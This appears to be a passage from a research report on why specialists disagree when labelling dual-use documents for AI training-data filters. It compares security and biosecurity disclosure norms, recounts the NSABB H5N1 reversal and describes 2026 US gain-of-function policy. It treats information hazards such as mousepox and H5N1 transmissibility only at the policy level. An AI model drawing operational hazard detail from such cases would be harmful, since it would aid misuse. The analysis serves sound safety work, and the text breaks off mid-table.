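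The boundaries scores are convincing evidence of two stable standards. The broader claim is less secure because the study had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so the effect of the philosophy can't be separated from personal habit. Each psychiatrist also rated every answer only once, so their consistency is unknown. The paper is also unclear about whether a high harm score means more harm or less. Its rubric description makes 5 the best score on every scale, but its analysis treats high harm scores as more harmful and uses them as evidence that C's judgments were coherent.

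A written rule on whether an answer must disclose that it came from an AI would probably have brought A's and C's scores much closer, though A and C would still have disagreed about whether the rule was a good one. Oesterling and colleagues argue that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing between values, so the people running a project can't always tell unclear wording from a dispute over values.

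Among biosecurity reviewers, risk tolerance is the nearest equivalent to a clinical philosophy. In Greene and colleagues' study, people who rated a project as riskier tended to recommend more precautions, but the correlation was only 0.49, so differences in perceived risk accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the number of precautions. Some of the rest is noise, and some probably reflects views about the burden of precautions, but different ideas of acceptable risk could explain much of it. Enthusiasm doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Greene and colleagues found no significant correlation between excitement about a project and perceived risk, though they had suspected that excited people would see less danger.

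### A test for each source

A project can find out which kind of disagreement it has by changing one thing at a time and asking for the label again.

| Source | Test | What reduces the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | The same person labels the document again some weeks later, without seeing the first label | Rest, retraining and a second check |
| Unclear scope | Rule the topic in or out, then relabel | A clearer rubric |
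| Different attackers | Relabel with one attacker specified | A clearer rubric |
| Missing information | Supply the missing file, then relabel | More facts, if anyone can find them |
| Beliefs about which step is hard | Each specialist predicts how many novices would complete the step, then sees trial results | More facts |
| Public availability | Time how long a novice takes to find the same information elsewhere | More facts, plus a rule on whether duplicates count |
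| Risk tolerance | Compare specialists' labels when their estimates of the danger match | Neither |

The first test should be whether specialists give the same text the same label twice, because the other tests mean little if they often contradict themselves. Many of the security analysts who rescored software flaws contradicted their earlier scores. Harvey and colleagues note that there is no accepted waiting period before relabelling, and a changed label isn't always a mistake, since a labeller's understanding of hazard may develop during the project.

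Oesterling and colleagues train a simple model on each person's past labels to infer which features of a text lead that person to call it unsafe. Asking specialists for their reasons is quicker, but people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The models predicted AI annotators' labels with more than 80% accuracy. The method would suit disputes about scope better than disputes about usefulness, because its features record what a text mentions, not whether its instructions would work. For a single disputed document, a project could remove one passage and see whose label changes.

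Specialists have to put numbers on their beliefs before anyone can tell whether they differ in risk tolerance. If the virologist and the analyst both estimate that the troubleshooting guide would raise a lone novice's chance of success by one percentage point, but still label it differently, they differ in how much risk they will accept, and more evidence about novices won't resolve that. The developer can get matching labels by writing a cut-off into the rubric, but someone still has to decide whether avoiding a one-point increase justifies losing a useful guide.

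## Why do computer security and biosecurity differ on disclosure?

Specialists usually judge a dual-use document by the habits of their own field. People in computer security have mostly learned to see publication as a way to get problems fixed, while people in biosecurity have learned to ask whether anyone should publish a finding at all. A panel that labels training data may include both, and each may apply their own field's habit to the other field's documents.

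### How computer security came to favour publication

The oldest argument for openness is that secrecy is a weak defence. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about the system except the key. An army can change a stolen key quickly, but if it relies on keeping its machine's design secret, it has to replace every machine once the enemy captures one. Cryptographers still follow this principle. They publish their designs, invite attacks and trust the designs that survive.

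In the 1990s, many security researchers applied similar reasoning to software flaws. They complained that makers often ignored private reports, since customers who didn't know about a flaw couldn't demand a repair. Some researchers began posting complete details on public mailing lists, a practice called full disclosure. The publicity pushed makers to fix the flaws. The details also helped administrators, who run different combinations of software and often can't tell from a vague warning whether their systems are exposed.

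Supporters add that defenders outnumber attackers, so most readers will use the details to protect systems. This is the weakest of their arguments, because one attacker with working code can break into thousands of systems whose administrators never read the list.

Most of the computer security field has since settled on coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline, then publishes the details when it passes, whether or not a repair is ready. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero team made 90 days a common standard after 2014. The deadline presses the maker to repair the flaw, and the private report keeps the details from most attackers until publication.

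Even full disclosure never meant publishing everything. Kerckhoffs wanted the key kept secret. In a message that appears in Farber's *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), David Byrden called it an oversimplification to assume that disclosure covers "every last detail".

### Why biosecurity specialists hold back

Biosecurity specialists often describe the problem in terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because learning that something is possible can be enough to start a capable person working on it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to a dangerous option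 among many harmless ones, even if every fact about it is already public.

The case for full disclosure does not obviously account for attention hazards, but biosecurity specialists can point to examples. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, describe how the Geneva protocols' public rejection of biological weapons led Japan to conclude that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and how American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, similarly criticises scientists who assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. They published their methods, and the press then explained the implications to the public.

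The case for restraint also depends on how slowly biological defences improve. A software maker can write one patch and send it to millions of machines overnight. A biological defence takes longer because researchers have to develop and test a vaccine or drug, and health workers then have to get it to people.

The effects of a single mistake can also spread around the world. According to *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022), the 1977 influenza epidemic probably began with Soviet vaccine trials or a laboratory accident, either of which would have reintroduced a strain from the 1950s. A deliberate release could be much worse. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it.

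These arguments do not make a general case for secrecy. Bostrom says that he catalogues the harms of information without weighing them against its benefits. Lewis and colleagues give an example of caution going wrong. In 2013, scientists reported that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment was known, but this also limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their tests contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins.

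### What decides whether disclosure helps

The law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why the two traditions give opposite advice. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he asked when disclosure improves security. He announced the work to a mailing list called Full Disclosure in a message titled *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004). There he contrasted the computer experts' cliché that "there is no security through obscurity" with the military one that "loose lips sink ships".

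Swire's model rates the relevant factors as high or low, without numbers, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. L is high for most software because an intruder can buy a copy and try thousands of inputs against it in private, so a hidden flaw may not stay hidden for long. L is much lower in biology, where a failed experiment can take weeks and leave a novice with no idea what went wrong.

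The arguments on both sides also depend on how quickly defenders can repair the weakness and how many attackers already know about it. One way to show how these factors interact is to count attacker-days, the number of attackers able to use a finding multiplied by the number of days until most targets are protected.

Suppose five attackers already know of a flaw in web server software and 100 would know after publication. If everyone else keeps quiet, the maker takes 1,000 days to repair it. Publication would cut this to 40 days, including ten for administrators to install the repair. With a private warning, the maker would repair it in 90 days and administrators would again need ten to install the repair.

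Suppose the numbers of attackers are the same, but the threat is a virus that defeats a vaccine. One laboratory working in secret would need ten years to protect most people with a new drug, while many laboratories working openly would need five. A trusted group could develop the drug in five years but would need another year to distribute it.

| Choice | Server flaw | Vaccine-defeating virus |
|---|---|---|
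| Keep it secret | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | 5 × 3,650 = 18,250 |
| Publish at once | 100 × 40 = 4,000 | 100 × 1,825 = 182,500 |
| Warn defenders, then publish once a remedy exists | 5 × 90 + 100 × 10 = 1,450 | 5 × 1,825 + 100 × 365 = 45,625 |

Publishing immediately helps only if it speeds up protection by a larger factor than it increases the number of attackers. For the server flaw, it produces 20 times as many attackers but makes protection 25 times as fast. For the virus, it makes protection only twice as fast. Coordinated disclosure does best for the server flaw, but for the virus it does worse than secrecy because attackers have a year to act while the drug is still reaching people. If the trusted group waited to publish until it had distributed the drug, the total for the virus would fall to 10,950, so coordinated disclosure could work in biology with a deadline of about six years.

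Publication becomes the better choice for the virus if most attackers already know. With 90 informed attackers instead of five, secrecy would result in 328,500 attacker-days, while publication would still result in 182,500. Lewis and colleagues reach the same conclusion qualitatively. They argue that scientists can share easy findings widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably know them already. When attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy finding can help many of them past an obstacle they couldn't overcome alone.

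One limitation of attacker-days is that they count a day when a database might be stolen the same as a day when a pandemic might start. Weighting days by potential harm would favour restraint in biology even more strongly.

Swire's approach had critics in his own audience, including the security researcher Dave Aitel, who rejected the idea that computer and physical security have no necessary difference. Aitel argued that people notice when somebody steals a chair but may never find out that somebody has broken into their computer. That difference is real, but it seems to fit within Swire's model, since intruders who go unnoticed can keep learning. Aitel also told Swire, on the Full Disclosure mailing list, to consider not publishing the paper.

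### How each field could mislabel the other's documents

Labellers for a pretraining filter face a different decision from an editor deciding whether to publish, because the document is usually public already and removing it only changes what a model can tell people. If a security specialist clears a text because publication forces repair, that benefit has already occurred. The remaining benefit is that a model trained on the text could help defenders. Biosecurity specialists' worries about drawing attention to a paper also carry less weight here, because a developer can remove it quietly, unless the list of removed papers leaks.

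Suppose a document describes a server flaw that the software's maker patched three years ago, and includes a short program that demonstrates the flaw. A lenient label looks right unless many important systems still run the old version, because most administrators have probably installed the patch and defenders learn from old flaws how to avoid new ones. A biosecurity specialist might still see complete instructions for causing harm, feel unsure how much harm, and flag the document out of caution. Security specialists routinely judge how far such a program is from a usable attack, as the three CyberDualEval experts did, whereas a virologist would mostly have to guess.

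A 2001 biology paper shows the opposite mistake. In it, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people worried that someone might use the same approach to make smallpox that defeats its vaccine. A future attacker with a model's help would face a population that takes years to protect. A security specialist could easily clear the paper despite this, for reasons that are all true: it has been public for 25 years, it warned defenders about a weakness, and a competent attacker might have worked it out anyway.

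Biosecurity specialists have never agreed about the mousepox paper. Lewis and colleagues recount that the Australian government leaned towards publication because another group might otherwise make a dangerous virus by accident. Critics saw only a danger to the public, and another team from the same institution thought the experiment unnecessary because its result was predictable. Some experts credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues judge that the possibility of catastrophe calls for a higher standard for disclosure, which is reasonable but doesn't settle whether this paper met that standard.

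How often labellers make either mistake is unknown. A developer could reduce the risk by having specialists label only documents from their own field, but many documents span fields. It would be better to have a rubric that covers how long the weakness will stay open, who already knows about it, and how much someone would learn from a failed attempt. These criteria can also distinguish documents within a field. A flaw in the control system of a power station that nobody can shut down for repairs may deserve a label closer to the mousepox paper's than to the server flaw's.

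### A biological weakness handled like a software flaw

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that people could use AI protein-design tools to rewrite hazardous proteins so that this software missed them. The researchers followed the procedure used in computer security, warning the people who run the screening and working with them on a fix before publishing. But they left the most sensitive details out of the paper and placed them under managed access, where applicants must pass a review to see them.

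This mixture makes sense given what each part of the information could do. The screening tools are software, so companies can update them quickly, and telling other screeners about the weakness helps them fix it. The redesigned sequences, however, describe possible toxins. A software update doesn't protect anyone from a toxin that somebody has already made, and it doesn't help with a company that doesn't screen. The screening system did not cover the majority of firms when Esvelt described it in 2018.

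Esvelt's own proposal also borrowed from computer security. It would check orders confidentially across an international network using one-way encryption, which scrambles data so that nobody can easily recover the original. The open paper and the restricted files in this case need different labels, but a labeller who went by subject would put both under biology. A security specialist may be the better judge of the paper.

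### A security discovery kept secret

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose secrecy in the field that Kerckhoffs's principle helped to shape. Their joint statement (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Three days earlier, ONCD, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for cybersecurity policy, codebreaking and infrastructure protection, had announced that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

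The slow remedy explains much of this restraint. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so organisations have to replace the encryption itself. Even on an accelerated schedule, Anthropic and OpenAI don't plan to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027. According to National Security Agency (NSA) guidance quoted in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Better encryption won't protect messages that have already been copied, so those messages, like human bodies and unlike servers, can't be patched.

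Cryptographers and security experts disagree about how far restraint should go. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) supports careful disclosure when defenders need time but objects to slowing the research itself, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

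Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument with approval. Yet *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites anonymous sources who say both companies and Google had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The same sources say the agency is considering security clearances for such work and a first look at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

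The case for secrecy depends heavily on how soon others will find the same weaknesses. One source told Reuters that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If rivals could repeat the discoveries that quickly, secrecy would delay them by about three months, while replacing encryption takes much longer. Secrecy could still hold off less capable attackers for years. The estimate covers models in general, though, and finding a particular weakness might take more or less time.

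Partial secrecy also reveals information. On the day of the official announcement, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the new guidance with the NSA's standing advice and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind of encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods, and Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. But Bostrom had warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and work harder on it.

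Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that silence harms defenders. Organisations that don't know what is broken may replace systems in a rush, which costs more and can take important services down. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details have promised secrecy, so they can't correct public guesses. The botulinum scientists' decision had a similar effect, since few people could check a claim that affected everyone.

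A specialist labelling academic papers on cryptography in 2025 would have had little reason to flag one about attacks on elliptic curves. The same paper may now be more useful to an attacker. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more or less hazardous over time, for instance when a technique becomes cheaper. A developer should therefore record the date of each hazard label and decide what would prompt a review. The release of a fix is a natural time to review the label on a software flaw, but the label on a cryptography paper may need review because of a discovery that the labeller isn't allowed to know about.

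## Why did the US biosecurity board reverse itself on the H5N1 papers?

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, recommended that two journals leave key details out of two bird flu studies. Three months later it recommended publishing both. New information had persuaded some members that the papers were less dangerous than they had first thought. The board also had two reasons unrelated to how dangerous the papers were. It had learned that nobody could make partial publication work, and that withholding the details might damage international cooperation on flu.

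### The first verdict

H5N1 bird flu rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died. Two groups with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. Health officials could use the papers as evidence that the virus might evolve this ability by itself, but the papers might also help someone produce such a virus on purpose.

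Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who served on the board, recounts in *H5N1* (2014) that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, and that the health department then asked the board for advice. The first copies reached eight members on 12 October 2011, according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, Scientific American's reprint of a 2012 *Nature* feature. Over the next five and a half weeks, the board exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. It then recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The government accepted the recommendation and announced it on 20 December.

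Board members explained in a January 2012 article that they judged the potential harm of publishing in full to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Official Statements* (2013) reprints the article.

Press accounts often describe this first verdict as unanimous. Holtcamp (2012), for instance, reports in *One Study, Two Paths* that all 23 members voted for redaction. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, gave the US Senate a more careful account in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012), saying that members unanimously opposed full publication but chose redaction by a split vote. He did not say what the other members wanted instead.

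### How redaction dropped out

The recommendation depended on a system for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and no such system existed. *Science* agreed to leave the details out only if the government produced a written plan for supplying them to responsible scientists who asked.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, most of them academic flu researchers, to read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers because the public health need was urgent. Nobody had worked out who would qualify for access, who would decide, or how to keep the details confidential once laboratories around the world had them. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could infer what was missing, because the methods were not new. That is a good reason to doubt that redaction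 would stop an expert attacker, but a less skilled one might still need the missing details.

The law made selective sharing harder. The Dutch government had begun using export-control rules to restrict Fouchier's paper. When the board met again in March, NIH director Francis Collins told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function Research of Concern* (2018) traces part of the difficulty to a 1985 presidential directive under which the results of basic research are either open or classified. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that "no agency was willing to take it on".

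Imperiale and Casadevall, two other board members, later wrote in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that the board effectively faced a yes-or-no decision.

### The second verdict

On 29 March 2012 the members spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts. They later questioned Fouchier for about two hours, and heard from flu researchers, health officials and, in a classified briefing, US intelligence staff. The next day, all 18 voting members backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper. On Fouchier's, 12 voted to publish the data, methods and conclusions, and six voted against.

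NSABB approved Fouchier's paper with conditions, which it listed in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The board wanted the paper to clarify some scientific points and to leave out any additional information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. The second condition may refer to a further, unpublished result that Fouchier had described at the meeting, though the board did not say so.

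The government accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after a dispute over whether Fouchier needed a Dutch export permit to submit it.

### New facts and new weighing

Immediately after the vote, the NSABB (2012) said that "additional information changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation". Much had changed since December, but only some of it was new evidence about the papers.

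| What changed | Was it a new fact about the papers' risks or benefits? |
|---|---|
| The authors clarified how the virus had affected the ferrets | Yes, but members disagreed about what it implied |
| Members saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild | Yes, about the benefits |
| Intelligence staff gave their view of the risks | Partly, but members could not check it |
| The US issued a new policy on overseeing DURC | No, it concerned current and future research projects |
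| Restricted sharing turned out to be unworkable | No, it removed an option |
| Members worried more about international cooperation | No, it was a cost of withholding the papers |

The clarification about the ferrets mattered most to the assessment of danger. In January, board members had written that one of the new viruses was still highly lethal. The authors then explained that ferrets which caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. The virus killed ferrets only when researchers put very high doses into their windpipes, according to a statement by the editor of *Science* in CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). The majority concluded that the virus did not appear to be both highly lethal and airborne.

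That can't explain the reversal on Kawaoka's paper, because the board already knew when it recommended redaction that his group had worked with a milder flu virus. In January, Nature's *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers* gave Keim's explanation of why the board wanted the paper redacted even though its virus was not highly pathogenic. By March every voting member favoured publishing the paper in full. The members had learned more about the benefits, lost the option of redaction and heard more about the political harm of withholding. The Kawaoka vote is therefore the clearest sign that the board was weighing a known danger differently.

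Kawaoka thought the board had been swayed by new information that viruses already circulating in birds needed very few changes to spread between ferrets. That was a reason to publish, since health officials would have more use for knowing which changes to watch for, but it could also have worried a member who was thinking about deliberate misuse.

The board's written test may have changed too. In its January article, the board considered whether the harm of full publication exceeded the benefits, and stressed how large the harm could be. In its March report, it supported publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a "significant and near-term risk", or the danger was too great for any benefit to justify. Under the first part of that test, a very large but distant danger is no reason to withhold a paper. The board's shorter statement, issued two weeks before the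 report, used "immediate" instead of "near-term". A labeller could easily reach different answers under the January and March tests. The January article was only a summary, though, so members may have had the same test in mind both times.

### Why only one paper split the board

The two votes differed mainly because the groups used different viruses. Kawaoka's group had reduced the risk by starting from a milder strain, whereas Fouchier's had altered wild bird flu directly. Keim told senators that the board saw Fouchier's approach as potentially very risky. Both laboratories exceeded the required safety standards, so laboratory safety did not explain the difference.

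The six dissenters gave two main reasons for opposing publication of Fouchier's paper. They thought the altered viruses appeared as lethal as the wild strain, so the manuscript was "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that the benefits would come soon. Viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and watching for the published changes could distract health workers from more important ones. Surveillance systems were in any case too slow to detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

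Formally, the two sides applied the same test but disagreed about the facts. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, saw no new data showing that Fouchier's virus was less virulent than the wild one. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre and was not on the board, made a similar argument in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing record, *Biological Security* (2012). Wild H5N1 also kills ferrets when researchers put it into the animals' windpipes, so the ferrets' deaths gave no reason to think the new virus would be milder in people.

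Inglesby's argument is strong, but the experiments couldn't settle the matter because they used few ferrets and nobody knew how the virus would behave in humans. Members therefore had to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and differences in their risk tolerance could affect that decision without appearing in anyone's written reasons. Keim said that even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy about it.

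The 12–6 split was a lot of disagreement, since two members picked at random would have voted the same way about 53% of the time. Pairs of DURC reviewers in Greene and colleagues' study agreed about as often on most precautions. The vote on Kawaoka's paper was unanimous. Members cast both votes after two days of shared briefings and discussion, so neither vote shows what they would have decided independently.

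### Was the evidence balanced?

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota who voted against Fouchier's paper, wrote to NIH two weeks after the meeting that officials had designed the agenda "to produce the outcome that occurred", though without any sinister motive. The letter leaked, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) sets out the complaints in detail, though Osterholm's own research centre publishes that news service. He objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves. He also objected that nobody from front-line bird flu control appeared, although the case for publication relied heavily on helping such people.

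Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, rejected the charge. As CIDRAP News reports in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she pointed out that members received a draft agenda a week beforehand and that Osterholm had not commented on it. Officials from WHO and the US agriculture department had represented surveillance and control. The board's task, she added, was to judge the revised manuscripts rather than to reconsider its verdict on the old ones. Osterholm also claimed to have recommended independent experts whom NIH did not invite, as Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, but Patterson said NIH had received no such suggestions.

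Keim largely conceded the objection to the witnesses. The main speakers were the researchers, who wanted their work published, and a collaborator with similar interests. Keim thought this did little harm because scientists routinely question each other's claims. This answer is reasonable for the ferret data, but Relman complained of having too little time to assess new results that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

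Before reversing itself, the board received a security briefing based on evidence too secret for its members to see. Keim told the Senate committee that they "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith". The briefers were confident that publication added little risk and that withholding the papers would do serious political harm. Keim believed that their confidence greatly affected members' decisions. Osterholm called the briefing "useless" because it ignored careless or rogue scientists and people who might want to attack livestock. Patterson replied that many members had found it thorough. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the research, trusted the intelligence agencies to tell the board what it needed to know.

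The critics have the stronger argument about how NIH chose the speakers. It is impossible to know whether a more balanced meeting would have ended differently, but four members changing sides would have reversed the result.

NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it had funded both studies, ran the board and gave grants to some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who supported publishing both papers, admitted thinking about the risk of upsetting a funder, but said the vote was based on conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Ehrlich later proposed replacing the board with a presidential commission that would have its own staff and budget, set its own agenda, and limit the role of any agency that had funded the work under review.

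A developer that hires specialists to label documents can have the same problem, since it usually chooses what they learn about likely attackers and the benefits of keeping a document. It could reduce the problem by having people with opposing views write the background material and letting labellers record which claims they couldn't check.

### A vote to publish was not a hazard label

The board's advice changed more than its view of the hazard. In March it still found that both manuscripts raised dual-use concerns, and several members, including Keim, would still have preferred controlled access to some of the data had that been feasible. Their votes were a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, so a classifier trained on them would label Kawaoka's paper harmless and Fouchier's probably harmless, which is not what the board believed.

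Labellers should therefore grade a document's hazard before anyone asks them whether to remove it, much as *BioTIER* keeps its tiers separate from its recommended actions. If the available actions change, the developer can choose a different one without asking specialists to reread the documents.

The board also approved particular versions of the papers and warned that adding certain information would require a new review. A web corpus may contain an early draft of a study, the published article, a news summary and a follow-up with the missing result, and a label for one of these may be wrong for the others. Each label needs to be linked to an exact text and to a note of what else the labeller had been told. Without that note, two specialists who had been briefed differently would appear to disagree about the document.

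The H5N1 case can't show how often expert panels split or change their minds. It involved one board and two papers on one virus, and the board saw them only because other people were already worried. Such work is rare; Fauci's institute classed ten of the 381 outside grants and contracts it checked in 2012 as DURC. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that in an earlier case in 2005, the board quickly supported publishing research on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, without much public debate. Keim later wished members had taken longer over that decision.

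The case can't show which change swayed the most votes, because so many happened at once and the meetings were closed. It also can't show which verdict was right, because the dissenters feared an unlikely catastrophe, and years without one would be likely even if they were correct.

Redaction may be easier for a training-data filter than it was for the board, because scientists can still read the full paper and nobody has to vet them. The objection from Geneva still applies, since a capable model might work out the missing details from the rest of the text. Redaction probably also works better when the hazardous details are in one place. In 2013, a journal had to withhold only the genetic sequence of the supposedly new botulinum toxin, whereas the flu papers' sensitive details were spread throughout their methods and results. Six people who had served on the board in 2012, from both sides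 of the Fouchier vote, discussed the toxin case in Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, and concluded that redaction was feasible for some publishers.

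## Do research review committees decide similar cases alike?

A committee at the researcher's own university or institute usually makes the first judgment about dual-use work, and few projects reach a national board like NSABB. Nobody appears to have published a study in which several real committees review the same project, so the evidence on whether they would agree is indirect.

### How committees identified research of concern

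Under the US policies of 2012 and 2014, a committee checked each project against a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins and a list of worrying outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. A project that matched both lists was DURC if the committee could "reasonably anticipate" serious misuse based on current understanding. The committee then assessed the risks and benefits of DURC projects and agreed a plan to reduce the risks, for example by using a weakened strain, tightening laboratory security or taking care over how to publish.

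The phrase "reasonably anticipate" rules out far-fetched scenarios but doesn't specify a probability. The lists probably did more to keep committees consistent, since two committees can't easily disagree about whether a named pathogen is on a list. But the lists miss some work that worries experts. None of the four student projects that Greene and colleagues used would have required a formal review, although at least one expert wanted to stop two of them.

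### Which US rules apply in late 2026

A 2024 policy would have kept the lists but lengthened them. NIH said it would have added all the pathogens in the highest risk group and most of those in the next. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, the White House issued an executive order calling for a revised or new policy within 120 days. NIH then withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy in its *Implementation Update*.

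The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, supersedes the 2012, 2014 and 2024 policies and a 2017 one on potential pandemic pathogens. DURC is therefore no longer the category that triggers federal review. The new category is dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government will not fund. Research belongs to it if it meets two conditions:

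- It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These are making a biological agent more harmful, undermining immunity or vaccines, helping the agent resist treatment or escape detection, helping it survive or spread, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making a population more susceptible to it, and recreating an extinct agent.
- It could have "significant negative societal consequences".

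Research that merely could produce one of these outcomes, with the same possible consequences, is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The government may fund it only after a new national body reviews it.

Much of this system was not yet in place in the autumn. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days. A suspension that began under the 2025 order continues until both the guidance and the national body are in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that projects already flagged remain paused. Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes, *Immediate*, which has entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up committees under the new policy.

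### What the new policy leaves to judgment

The July policy requires scientists to state in writing, before applying for federal money, whether their project meets either definition. If it might, they work with the committee on an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. If a funder is considering the project, the scientists and the committee prepare a full assessment and a mitigation plan, and the national body makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days. The committee then checks the plan at least once a year.

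The US government describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. The new approach covers more of the dangerous work, but it also gives committees more to disagree about. The students' cockroach-killing fungus, for example, was on no list, but under the new policy it counts as a biological agent because it is a microorganism that can kill an animal. The students also made it more lethal, so the decision depends on the societal consequences. One committee could reasonably find that having fewer cockroaches would harm nobody. Another might worry that someone could apply the same methods to a more dangerous pathogen, since the consequences can include an "information hazard".

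Under the policy, an outcome has "the potential" to occur if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". This definition works less well when experts' expectations differ, as those of DURC reviewers often do. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objects to the breadth of the categories and fears that the policy will hamper the response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

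A single national body should make decisions more consistent for the projects that reach it. Most of the inconsistency may then move to an earlier step, when thousands of scientists decide whether their own work needs review. They have reason to report work when unsure, because an unnecessary report takes only time, but their institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years if they fail to report dangerous work.

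### Who happens to be on the committee

Greene and colleagues used their survey to estimate how often chance alone would leave an opinion out of a five-person committee. Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project would have stopped it. If a quarter of all qualified experts agree with them, and an institution picks five at random, the probability that none of the five would stop the project is

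(6/8)⁵ = 0.237

or about 24%. One of eight experts would have stopped the psilocybin project, which gives (7/8)⁵, or about 51%. The same assumptions also show how often two committees would differ:

| Share of experts who would stop the project | Committee has no such member | Only one of two committees has such a member | Most of a committee's members would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
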